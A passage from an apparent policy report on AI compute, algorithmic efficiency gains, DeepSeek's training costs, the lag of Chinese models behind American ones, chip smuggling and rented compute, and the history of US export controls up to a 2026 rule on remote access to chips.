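Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 paper by measuring its parts. In tests called ablations, they took a small Transformer, the modern kind of model, and replaced one component at a time with an older version to see how much more compute it needed for the same result. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements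 partly overlap. The total was still under 100-fold after including other researchers' estimates for changes the team couldn't test.

Those tests used very small models. To find out whether the gains grew with scale, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and measured how fast their errors fell. Part of the error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest shrank in proportion to

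*C*^(−0.067) for the LSTM and *C*^(−0.093) for the Transformer

Ten times as much compute cut the LSTM's avoidable error by about 14% and the Transformer's by about 19%. This difference compounds as training runs get larger. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. By contrast, giving the Transformer four older components hardly changed how fast it improved with more compute.

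The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting mistaken advice about how to use extra compute. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of it into more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that parameters and training data should grow together, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. The two rules work about equally well at the sizes the 2020 team tested. In much larger runs, following the older rule wastes more and more compute because the model gets too little data.

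Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale they estimated a gain of 352 from the Transformer, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 from everything else:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their own total, before rounding, is 3,360. Because the gains multiply, the sensible way to divide the credit is by logarithms. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together give 1,309, and

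log 1,309 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.88

so these two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times larger than the total, a gap that better data or errors in the curves might explain.

If this is right, much of the progress that looked like steady invention came from developers getting more out of two old ideas as their budgets grew. The measured rate of improvement then depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

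The benefits also went mainly to developers with large budgets. For someone training with a tiny 10^16 FLOP, total algorithmic progress could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. For developers at the frontier, algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor in the thousands.

The main weakness of this work is how far it extrapolates from small experiments. The largest model had under 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the compute to which the team extended its curves. Over that range, a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, and with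 a calculation more sensitive to such errors it ranged from 17 to over two million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more reliable than the total. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so LSTMs may be better than these results suggest.

Other work also suggests that efficiency gains grow with scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three refinements that work at any size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain in tests on a small version of GPT-2. It contrasts this with a gain of 10- to 50-fold for the Transformer at large scale, a figure from earlier research. Forethought adds that Gundlach's team may have underestimated how much gains grow with scale. The team counted mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, while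 two other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept rising with compute.

This pattern comes mostly from companies with growing budgets, so it may be a poor guide to what a company without a growing budget will discover. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up. A developer with a fixed amount of compute would look for methods that get more out of small runs, and might find them. This fits Brookings' worry that chip shortages push Chinese engineers towards efficiency.

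### What compute explains at the frontier

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to divide the differences in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, among training compute, progress shared by the whole field, each company's own methods, and factors specific to each model. It estimates that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

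Compute explained only about a third of the variation in performance across all 809 models, but 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The best model of the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% with an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. That much extra compute would on its own have produced a larger improvement, but GPT-4.5 used it comparatively inefficiently.

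Modest abilities came to need much less compute over the same years. The smallest run with which a major developer had reached a score of 15%, adjusted for lucky guesses, fell from about 10^23.1 FLOP to 10^21.4, or 50-fold. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. Shared progress and companies' own methods, which Mertens and colleagues take to include the use of stronger models as teachers, contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. Shared progress alone reduced the compute needed 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the 2024 estimate.

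Efficiency also varied a lot between and within companies. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers' models. Within a single company, after adjusting for release date, an unusually efficient model could be 41 times as efficient as an unusually inefficient one. Officials responding to an efficiency shock should therefore treat one unusually efficient model as weak evidence that its developer has found a lasting advantage.

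The data behind these results end in March 2025 and come largely from one benchmark, although a mathematics test gave a similar picture, with compute explaining about three-quarters of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues had to use outsiders' estimates of compute for the largest private models, but leaving those models out didn't change the main finding. A more important limitation is that they excluded reasoning models, which have since become central to the frontier. Adding the ten excluded models made progress at the frontier depend less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Compute's share for today's best models may well be below 80%.

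The regression also treats compute and methods as separate, but Gundlach's results suggest they aren't. If the Transformer helps most in large training runs, some of the improvement that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute comes from a method that needs a lot of compute. This doesn't weaken the case for chip controls, because a developer without that compute would miss out on the improvement either way.

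### Who keeps up

More efficient algorithms can help followers reach abilities that a leader already had, while compute still largely determines how far the leader can go. The evidence on catch-up supports Hooker and Barnett. A model's training compute becomes a worse guide to its abilities every year. Barnett cites estimates of efficiency gains from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and even the lower estimates are fast enough to undermine a fixed legal compute threshold. The rate of improvement determines how long compute controls would keep working.

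The evidence on the frontier supports Amodei. It also gives some support to Anthropic's stronger claim that compute multiplies progress in algorithms, because a method that helps only in large runs is hard to discover without them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such a method could even worsen performance in a small test, and a developer short of chips would probably discard it.

Efficiency gains can also support the case for stressing adoption. If last year's abilities are enough for most work, cheap models matter more than the best one. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), a Mozilla executive told Axios that models costing up to 50 times less were good enough for many routine tasks.

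How secure the leader is depends on how far behind the followers are. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could make up the difference through cleverness. Such a developer may take more risks with new ideas, but the leaders have more chips for experiments and pay researchers more. Each side can also copy the other's methods. Distillation is the one approach that clearly favours the follower, and the newsletter estimates that it saves compute several-fold, probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. It also works less well as the student model shrinks. A version of DeepSeek's R1 distilled into a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34% on a hard science test, compared with 72% for R1 itself.

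Followers have nonetheless stayed close in 2026. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came third on the index that Scher used, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Moonshot did this with far fewer resources than either company and with little help from distillation. Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Kimi K3's high score on general benchmarks is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large compute advantage guarantees a long lead, though it doesn't refute Amodei's estimate about cyber abilities.

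The four-month lag is easier to reconcile with the figures for efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute behind the largest models at about fivefold a year. If a follower's compute grows as fast and efficiency improves threefold a year, its effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and it can make up a tenfold shortage in about ten months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it needs seven months. The leader stays ahead, but only by months. The actual lag of four months is shorter still, perhaps because the real gap in compute is less than tenfold or because benchmarks overstate the followers' performance. If chip controls stopped the follower's compute from growing, it would take one to two years to catch up with the leader's present model at the same rates of efficiency improvement, and the delay would lengthen every year that the leader kept building.

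## Does chip scarcity still hold developers back?

Chip controls can lengthen China's lag only if they keep compute from Chinese developers. DeepSeek is the usual test case because it built models close to the American frontier while the controls were in force, and it published what it used to train them. Many people concluded from its success that scarcity no longer mattered. Whether they were right depends on what the models actually cost, where Chinese developers have been getting their chips, and whether anything changed when Washington tightened access in late 2026.

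### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia had designed the H800 for China, with slower links between chips than the otherwise similar H100, to comply with the American limits of 2022. It could sell the H800 there until Washington tightened those limits in October 2023. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. DeepSeek priced this at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

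2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the European threshold. Spread over the 2.664 million GPU-hours reported for the main training stage, it comes to about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip. The H800 can do roughly three times that at peak, so there is no sign that DeepSeek understated its hours.

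DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further and rewarding it for correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a preliminary version, R1-Zero, took 512 H800s about 198 hours, and that R1 itself took the same chips about 80 hours. Including preparing examples, the total was 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent. That is about 5% of what V3 took.

These costs leave out a lot. V3's total excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, algorithms and data. R1's excludes V3, which R1 depended on, and the tests that DeepSeek ran beforehand on a smaller model with older A100 chips. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an R1 model, whose training isn't included in V3's total. DeepSeek also based its figures on the price of renting chips. Buying the 2,048 chips used for V3 at around $30,000 each would have cost over $60 million. DeepSeek was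 open about leaving out the research, but most headlines omitted this and presented the $6 million cost of one training run as the cost of catching up with America.

### January 2025 and the efficiency trend

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed close to o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had opened to outside programmers about five weeks earlier. R1 scored 71.5% to o1's 75.7% on a hard science test, and 65.9% to o1's 63.4% on a set of programming problems. A week after the release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, then the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. Investors seem to have feared that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales, but by that summer Nvidia was worth more than before the fall.

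How far V3 departed from the existing trend depends on which older model is the baseline. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly 12 times as much as V3, and V3 was the better model on most tests. A nearly 12-fold reduction in five months is equivalent to about 350-fold a year, far above almost any estimate of the normal rate. But outsiders usually put OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, six times as much as V3. Spread over the 21 months between the two models, that reduction is a little under threefold a year.

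Neither comparison is quite fair. Comparing V3 with Llama overstates the advance, because Meta had chosen a simple design in which every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. V3 was also a much better model than GPT-4, so that comparison understates the advance. V3 was probably on the trend or somewhat ahead of it, as Amodei also concluded from Anthropic's own costs, and investors were far more surprised than the trend justified.

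### Where the chips came from

DeepSeek's success with V3 and R1 doesn't show that chip scarcity doesn't matter, because DeepSeek may not have been short of chips. It used types of chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China in 2022 or 2023, and a company that stocked up then could train on them for years. The two models are therefore weak evidence about what the later, stricter export controls can do.

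Other developers have relied on smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Amodei had thought smugglers might get tens of thousands into the country.

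Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. When a server goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, but China records an import from Taiwan because it lists the country of manufacture. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Some of these are ordinary servers, which the export controls don't cover. But the shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per server, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only machines full of AI chips cost that much. They estimate that this trade will be worth $11 billion or more in 2026, and believe that an even larger flow passes through the United States.

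The average price rose sharply only in 2026, so the trade figures can't show that smuggled chips helped DeepSeek in 2024. They are more relevant to why Chinese models have stayed close since then. The 1.5-gigawatt total also depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to its clients, so outsiders can't easily check it.

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries, and until November 2026 this was generally lawful. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this rented compute to grow from the equivalent of about one million H100 chips at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

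Learning from American models saved compute as well. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It found that Chinese developers were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' outputs, partly to make up for the chip controls. This practice, called distillation, is legal and common elsewhere too, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute it has saved in any one model.

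With all these routes open, the record up to late 2026 mostly shows how Chinese developers perform under leaky controls. They might do much worse with only the compute the controls were meant to allow.

### How far behind Chinese models are

On an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found in November 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the American leaders. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

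Measured in points, the gap looks smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a 2.7% difference between the two countries' best models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts, who put the average gap at 10% to 15% over the previous year, before it fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-run newspaper China Daily. Later that month, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind the best American model, according to the South Korean news report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

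A gap of 3% and a lag of eight months can both be right, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a benchmark. If the leaders gain only a few points in eight months, a follower eight months behind will trail by only a few points.

The lag in months also depends on how it is measured, because companies release models at intervals. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three methods. In an invented example, the best American model scores 60 in January, a new one scores 70 in July, and a Chinese model scores 65 in October. The lag is three months if counted from the American model just above it, nine if counted from the one just below it, and six if counted from April, when a straight line between the American scores passes 65. The blogger prefers fitted lines, which seems sensible, but a reader comparing two published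 lags should check the method before deciding that the gap has changed.

General scores can also hide larger gaps in abilities that matter to governments. In cyberattack tests by the British and American governments in July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But by late October, a DeepSeek model had come second overall in Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity evaluation, 박 reports. Either DeepSeek was much better at cybersecurity tasks than Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, or the gap had closed quickly, or the two tests measure different skills.

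Together, figures from Epoch AI and CAISI suggest that the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind for much of 2026. The gap does not appear to have widened over four years of chip controls. This is evidence against the controls having had a large effect in that time, although the gap might have disappeared without them.

### Shortages and delays in late 2026

Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that his team knew how to train its models but was held back by compute, according to the Chinese news report *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (冀, 2026). He was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to emphasize problems that money could fix.

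On 16 November, DeepSeek put new limits on its free app and website, which it blamed on insufficient computing power. Some users reached their daily quota in under two hours, and the maximum input fell to about 40,000 characters, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. Demand had grown fast. On OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many companies' models, weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November, 冀 reports. DeepSeek's service had also failed for five hours on 15 October.

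The shortage was real, but the new American rule on renting chips abroad didn't cause it, since the rule took effect three days after the limits appeared. Even a company with all the Nvidia chips it could afford might have struggled when use of a model nearly quadrupled in two months. The shortage was of compute for inference, so it held back adoption directly, but held back the training of new models only to the extent that training and inference use the same chips.

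The rule disrupted supply almost immediately. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Kok and colleagues. The rule's effect on models is much less clear. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, who said its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule. One of them partly blamed American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The rule was only a week old at the time. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) presents the same delay as a sign that the restrictions were already disrupting start-ups,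 a stronger claim than the earlier report supports.

The other reported delays are forecasts. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more, but only if it loses all its overseas compute. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, infers that Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect training timelines. Executives don't often volunteer bad news to investors, so the warning deserves some weight.

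| Company | Observed by early December 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release, partly because of safeguards against distillation | Release in the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | No delay reported | A year or more between major releases, if it loses all overseas compute |
| Tencent | Reconsidering its 2027 chip budget | Longer training for its next models |
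| Alibaba | Released Qwen4-Max in the week the rule took effect | Possible cut to its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres |

### Chinese chips and the future compute gap

How many of these forecasts come true depends on how quickly Chinese factories can replace the chip supply developers have lost. AsiaOne reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may move up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, partly towards chips they design themselves.

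Domestic chips are hard to get even for developers that have budgeted for them. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Taiwan's TSMC also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers and steered them towards much older processes. Nvidia supplied 55% of China's AI chips in 2025, so domestic chipmakers have a large share to replace. Beijing has added to the shortage by withholding approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Lau nonetheless thinks the domestic industry is progressing very fast.

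Rhodium Group has estimated how the total compute installed in the United States would compare with the total available to Chinese firms under two policy scenarios. In the transactional scenario, Chinese companies may rent American chips only through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the US government enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has one version with weak growth in Chinese chip production and one with strong growth.

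| US compute as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip growth | 2030, strong Chinese chip growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional scenario | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict scenario | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Under strict controls, the gap in 2030 depends more on how well Chinese chip factories do than on any other factor in the estimate. If they do well, the United States has a fivefold lead, the same as under the transactional policy with weak Chinese production. This gives some support to Huang's warning about self-reliance, particularly if the strict controls cause the factories to do well. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies.

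A larger compute gap lengthens the lag by less than one might expect. With the illustrative rates used earlier, fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency each year, a follower needs about seven months to match the leader's present model across a fivefold gap:

log 5 / log 15 ≈ 0.59 years

With a seventeenfold gap, it needs a little over a year. That extra half-year would matter a lot if AI were about to start building its own successors, and much less otherwise. National totals also don't show exactly how much compute any one developer can use. Several companies share the American compute, while China could concentrate more of its own on one or two.

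### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

DeepSeek's success can also be read as partly a result of the chip shortage. V3's engineers stored many numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which saves memory and speeds up the arithmetic. They also kept chips calculating while data moved between them, which is especially useful when the links between chips are slow. In November 2026, Z.AI similarly claimed that GLM-5.4's new design let a model with 750 billion parameters match others with two to three trillion. Bloomberg Intelligence sees a general pattern in which American companies use plentiful chips to maximise performance, while Chinese companies try to use less computing power, perhaps giving up some performance.

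Chip scarcity probably did make developers focus on efficiency. But companies with plenty of chips want efficiency too, since it lets them train better models on the same hardware. In the analysis by Mertens and colleagues, Microsoft's models used compute far more efficiently than DeepSeek's, although Microsoft was not short of chips.

Scarcity can also make developers more efficient and still leave them worse off. What a developer can achieve depends roughly on its compute multiplied by its efficiency. Suppose that controls cut a company's compute to a fifth of what it would have had, and that the shortage drives its engineers to become twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. The company then has

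1/5 × 2 = 2/5

of the effective compute it would have had without the controls. To break even, its engineers would have to become five times as efficient. And if they publish their methods, as DeepSeek did, their American rivals gain too. So the fact that Chinese engineers responded to the controls with clever ideas, which is well supported, doesn't establish that the controls backfired.

The November 2026 rule offers a better test than DeepSeek did, because it affects some companies much more than others. Moonshot rents its compute and prefers overseas suppliers, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu own data centres and hardware in China. If scarcity holds developers back, Moonshot should fall behind those three during 2027, with longer gaps between releases and lower scores relative to theirs. If scarcity makes developers efficient enough to make up for it, Moonshot should keep pace while using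 visibly less compute for each level of ability.

The test will need accurate compute figures, which Chinese companies seldom publish in as much detail as DeepSeek did for V3. It will also need to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of safeguards against distillation, which American companies were strengthening at the same time. Those safeguards would slow a developer that had relied heavily on American models' outputs, even if it had all the chips it wanted. The most informative cases will be companies that lost rented compute but had made little use of distillation.

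## How the United States and China revised their strategies

The November 2026 rule on rented chips was the latest of many changes to American chip controls. Most of these changes followed events such as a trade negotiation or a new Nvidia chip just inside the limits, rather than breakthroughs like DeepSeek's, which suggests that officials were mostly not responding to more efficient algorithms. China changed its strategy over the same years, partly because it was short of chips and partly because its government turned down chips it could have bought.

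### Chips that fitted under the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives military reasons, stating that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens. BIS would normally refuse a licence. No single invention prompted the rule, so there is no delay between invention and response to measure.

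The 2022 controls covered a chip only if it both calculated and exchanged data fast. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the limit on data exchange as 600 gigabytes a second. This speed matters because developers split large training runs across thousands of chips, which must constantly share results. About a month after the new controls came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but escaped them because its links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, which DeepSeek later used for V3, followed in March 2023.

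BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023, eleven months after the A800 appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The revision dropped link speed altogether and introduced a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

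312 × 16 = 4,992

The new limit was 4,800. Nvidia had slowed only the A800's links, so the chip had the same score as the A100 and now needed a licence too.

Companies could also have avoided a limit on TPP alone by selling a larger number of smaller chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the revision's other new measure, performance density, as a counter to this. Density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92, which means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. The same TPP spread over 800 square millimetres gives a density of 2, which escaped the controls, but a buyer would need a lot of silicon for very little computing.

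Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted under these limits as well. It does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

148 × 16 = 2,368

The revised controls covered chips with the H20's performance density, about 2.9, only if their total processing performance was at least 2,400. The H20 was reported in November 2023, within a month of the revision, but the United States did not restrict it until April 2025. BIS had refused to give companies six months' notice of the 2022 rule because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile. Those buyers then had about a year to buy the A800 and H800, and another seventeen months to buy the H20.

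### The diffusion rule

By late 2024, the larger problem was chips that reached Chinese companies indirectly. In October 2024, analysts found a component from Taiwan's TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) describes a December package that added 140 organisations to a list of restricted buyers and also covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for chip factories to make on their customers.

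The AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, went much further. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies, and also covered the parameters of some of the most powerful models. It mainly aimed to stop chips reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in friendly countries. DeepSeek released R1 five days later, so R1 can't have prompted the rule.

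In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. R1 could have been a reason to withdraw it, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, presents that decision in the context of protests from industry and from American partners and allies. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. In the eighteen months between, companies couldn't be sure which parts still applied, because some restated older guidance.

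### Reversals on the H20 and H200

Efficiency most plausibly influenced policy in the case of Nvidia's H20 chip. The H20 was slow at calculation but had very fast memory, which suits inference, so reasoning models like R1 made the unchanged chip more valuable to Chinese developers in early 2025. American officials were discussing limits on it within days of the fall in Nvidia's share price that January, and in April they told Nvidia that it would need an export licence. But their stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a concern dating from 2022, so efficiency was probably a contributing cause at most.

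Three months later, during trade talks with Beijing, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 it also allowed sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Eighteen of the world's twenty largest clusters mainly used chips of the H200's generation at that point, according to Dotterrer's essay for the Modern War Institute. Huang's argument for keeping China dependent on American technology was a strategic case for allowing the sales, but no technical change had prompted the decision.

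Companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and Commerce approved 879,868, according to licence records that a committee of Congress released in November 2026 (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). The approved chips included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after Commerce had approved their licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

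In the table below, each delay starts when the development that the change responded to became public. "Evasion" includes legal ways around a rule, such as designing a chip to stay within its limits.

| Date | Change | What it answered | Delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips for China | Chinese military use of computing | No clear starting point | Security policy |
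| October 2023 | TPP and density replace link speed | The A800 | 11 months | Evasion |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Diversion and overseas data centres | 15 months after BIS first asked about cloud access | Evasion |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | The H20 | 17 months | Evasion, perhaps also efficiency |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped | Protests from industry and allies | 4 months after the rule | Politics |
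| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Trade talks | 3 months after the ban | Politics |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | No technical change | Not applicable | Politics |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres | Renting of chips abroad | 37 months after BIS first asked about cloud access | Evasion, with politics setting the date |

### The rule on remote access

The earlier controls covered shipping chips to China but not renting them elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A data centre that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027 to get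 a licence. One that takes on such customers later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips lawfully for another purpose.

BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It exempted systems that recommend products and videos, which leaves online shops and social media companies considerable freedom. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad.

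"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a linked group of them. An H100 or H800 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the line is at

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for V3, well over the line. But training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which a cluster at the line, with 760 chips, could supply in about five months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then after one year the same cluster could train an equally good model in under two months. The rule is therefore more exposed to efficiency gains than an outright ban on shipping a particular chip. It is still a serious obstacle at the frontier. At the speed V3's chips achieved, a cluster at the line would complete about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. It would need about twelve years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size the largest developers had passed by 2025.

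The Commerce Department did not drive the rule, although BIS is part of it. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Rhodium Group explains the background. The Singapore company Megaspeed was under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Leaks in early November about Jensen Huang's relationship with one of its executives turned the case into a scandal. Reports followed that Commerce had paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that it had delayed restricting Megaspeed for months even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. The rule came out days before President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping. Commerce restricted Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on 23 November.

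Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. That is probably right about the timing, but officials had known about the gap since at least October 2023, when BIS asked the public what regulations it might need for companies that rent out computing power, and how those companies could tell that a customer was developing a powerful model. Morrison Foerster notes that people in the industry had expected parts of the new rule. The scandal probably shifted power from officials who were reluctant to act to others who already wanted to.

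### The Pentagon's turn to adoption

While Commerce was approving H200 sales, the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy in January 2026 that put much more weight on using AI quickly. In it, the Pentagon told the armed forces to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". Cycle time is how long it takes for units to start using an available technology, and then to move to the next version.

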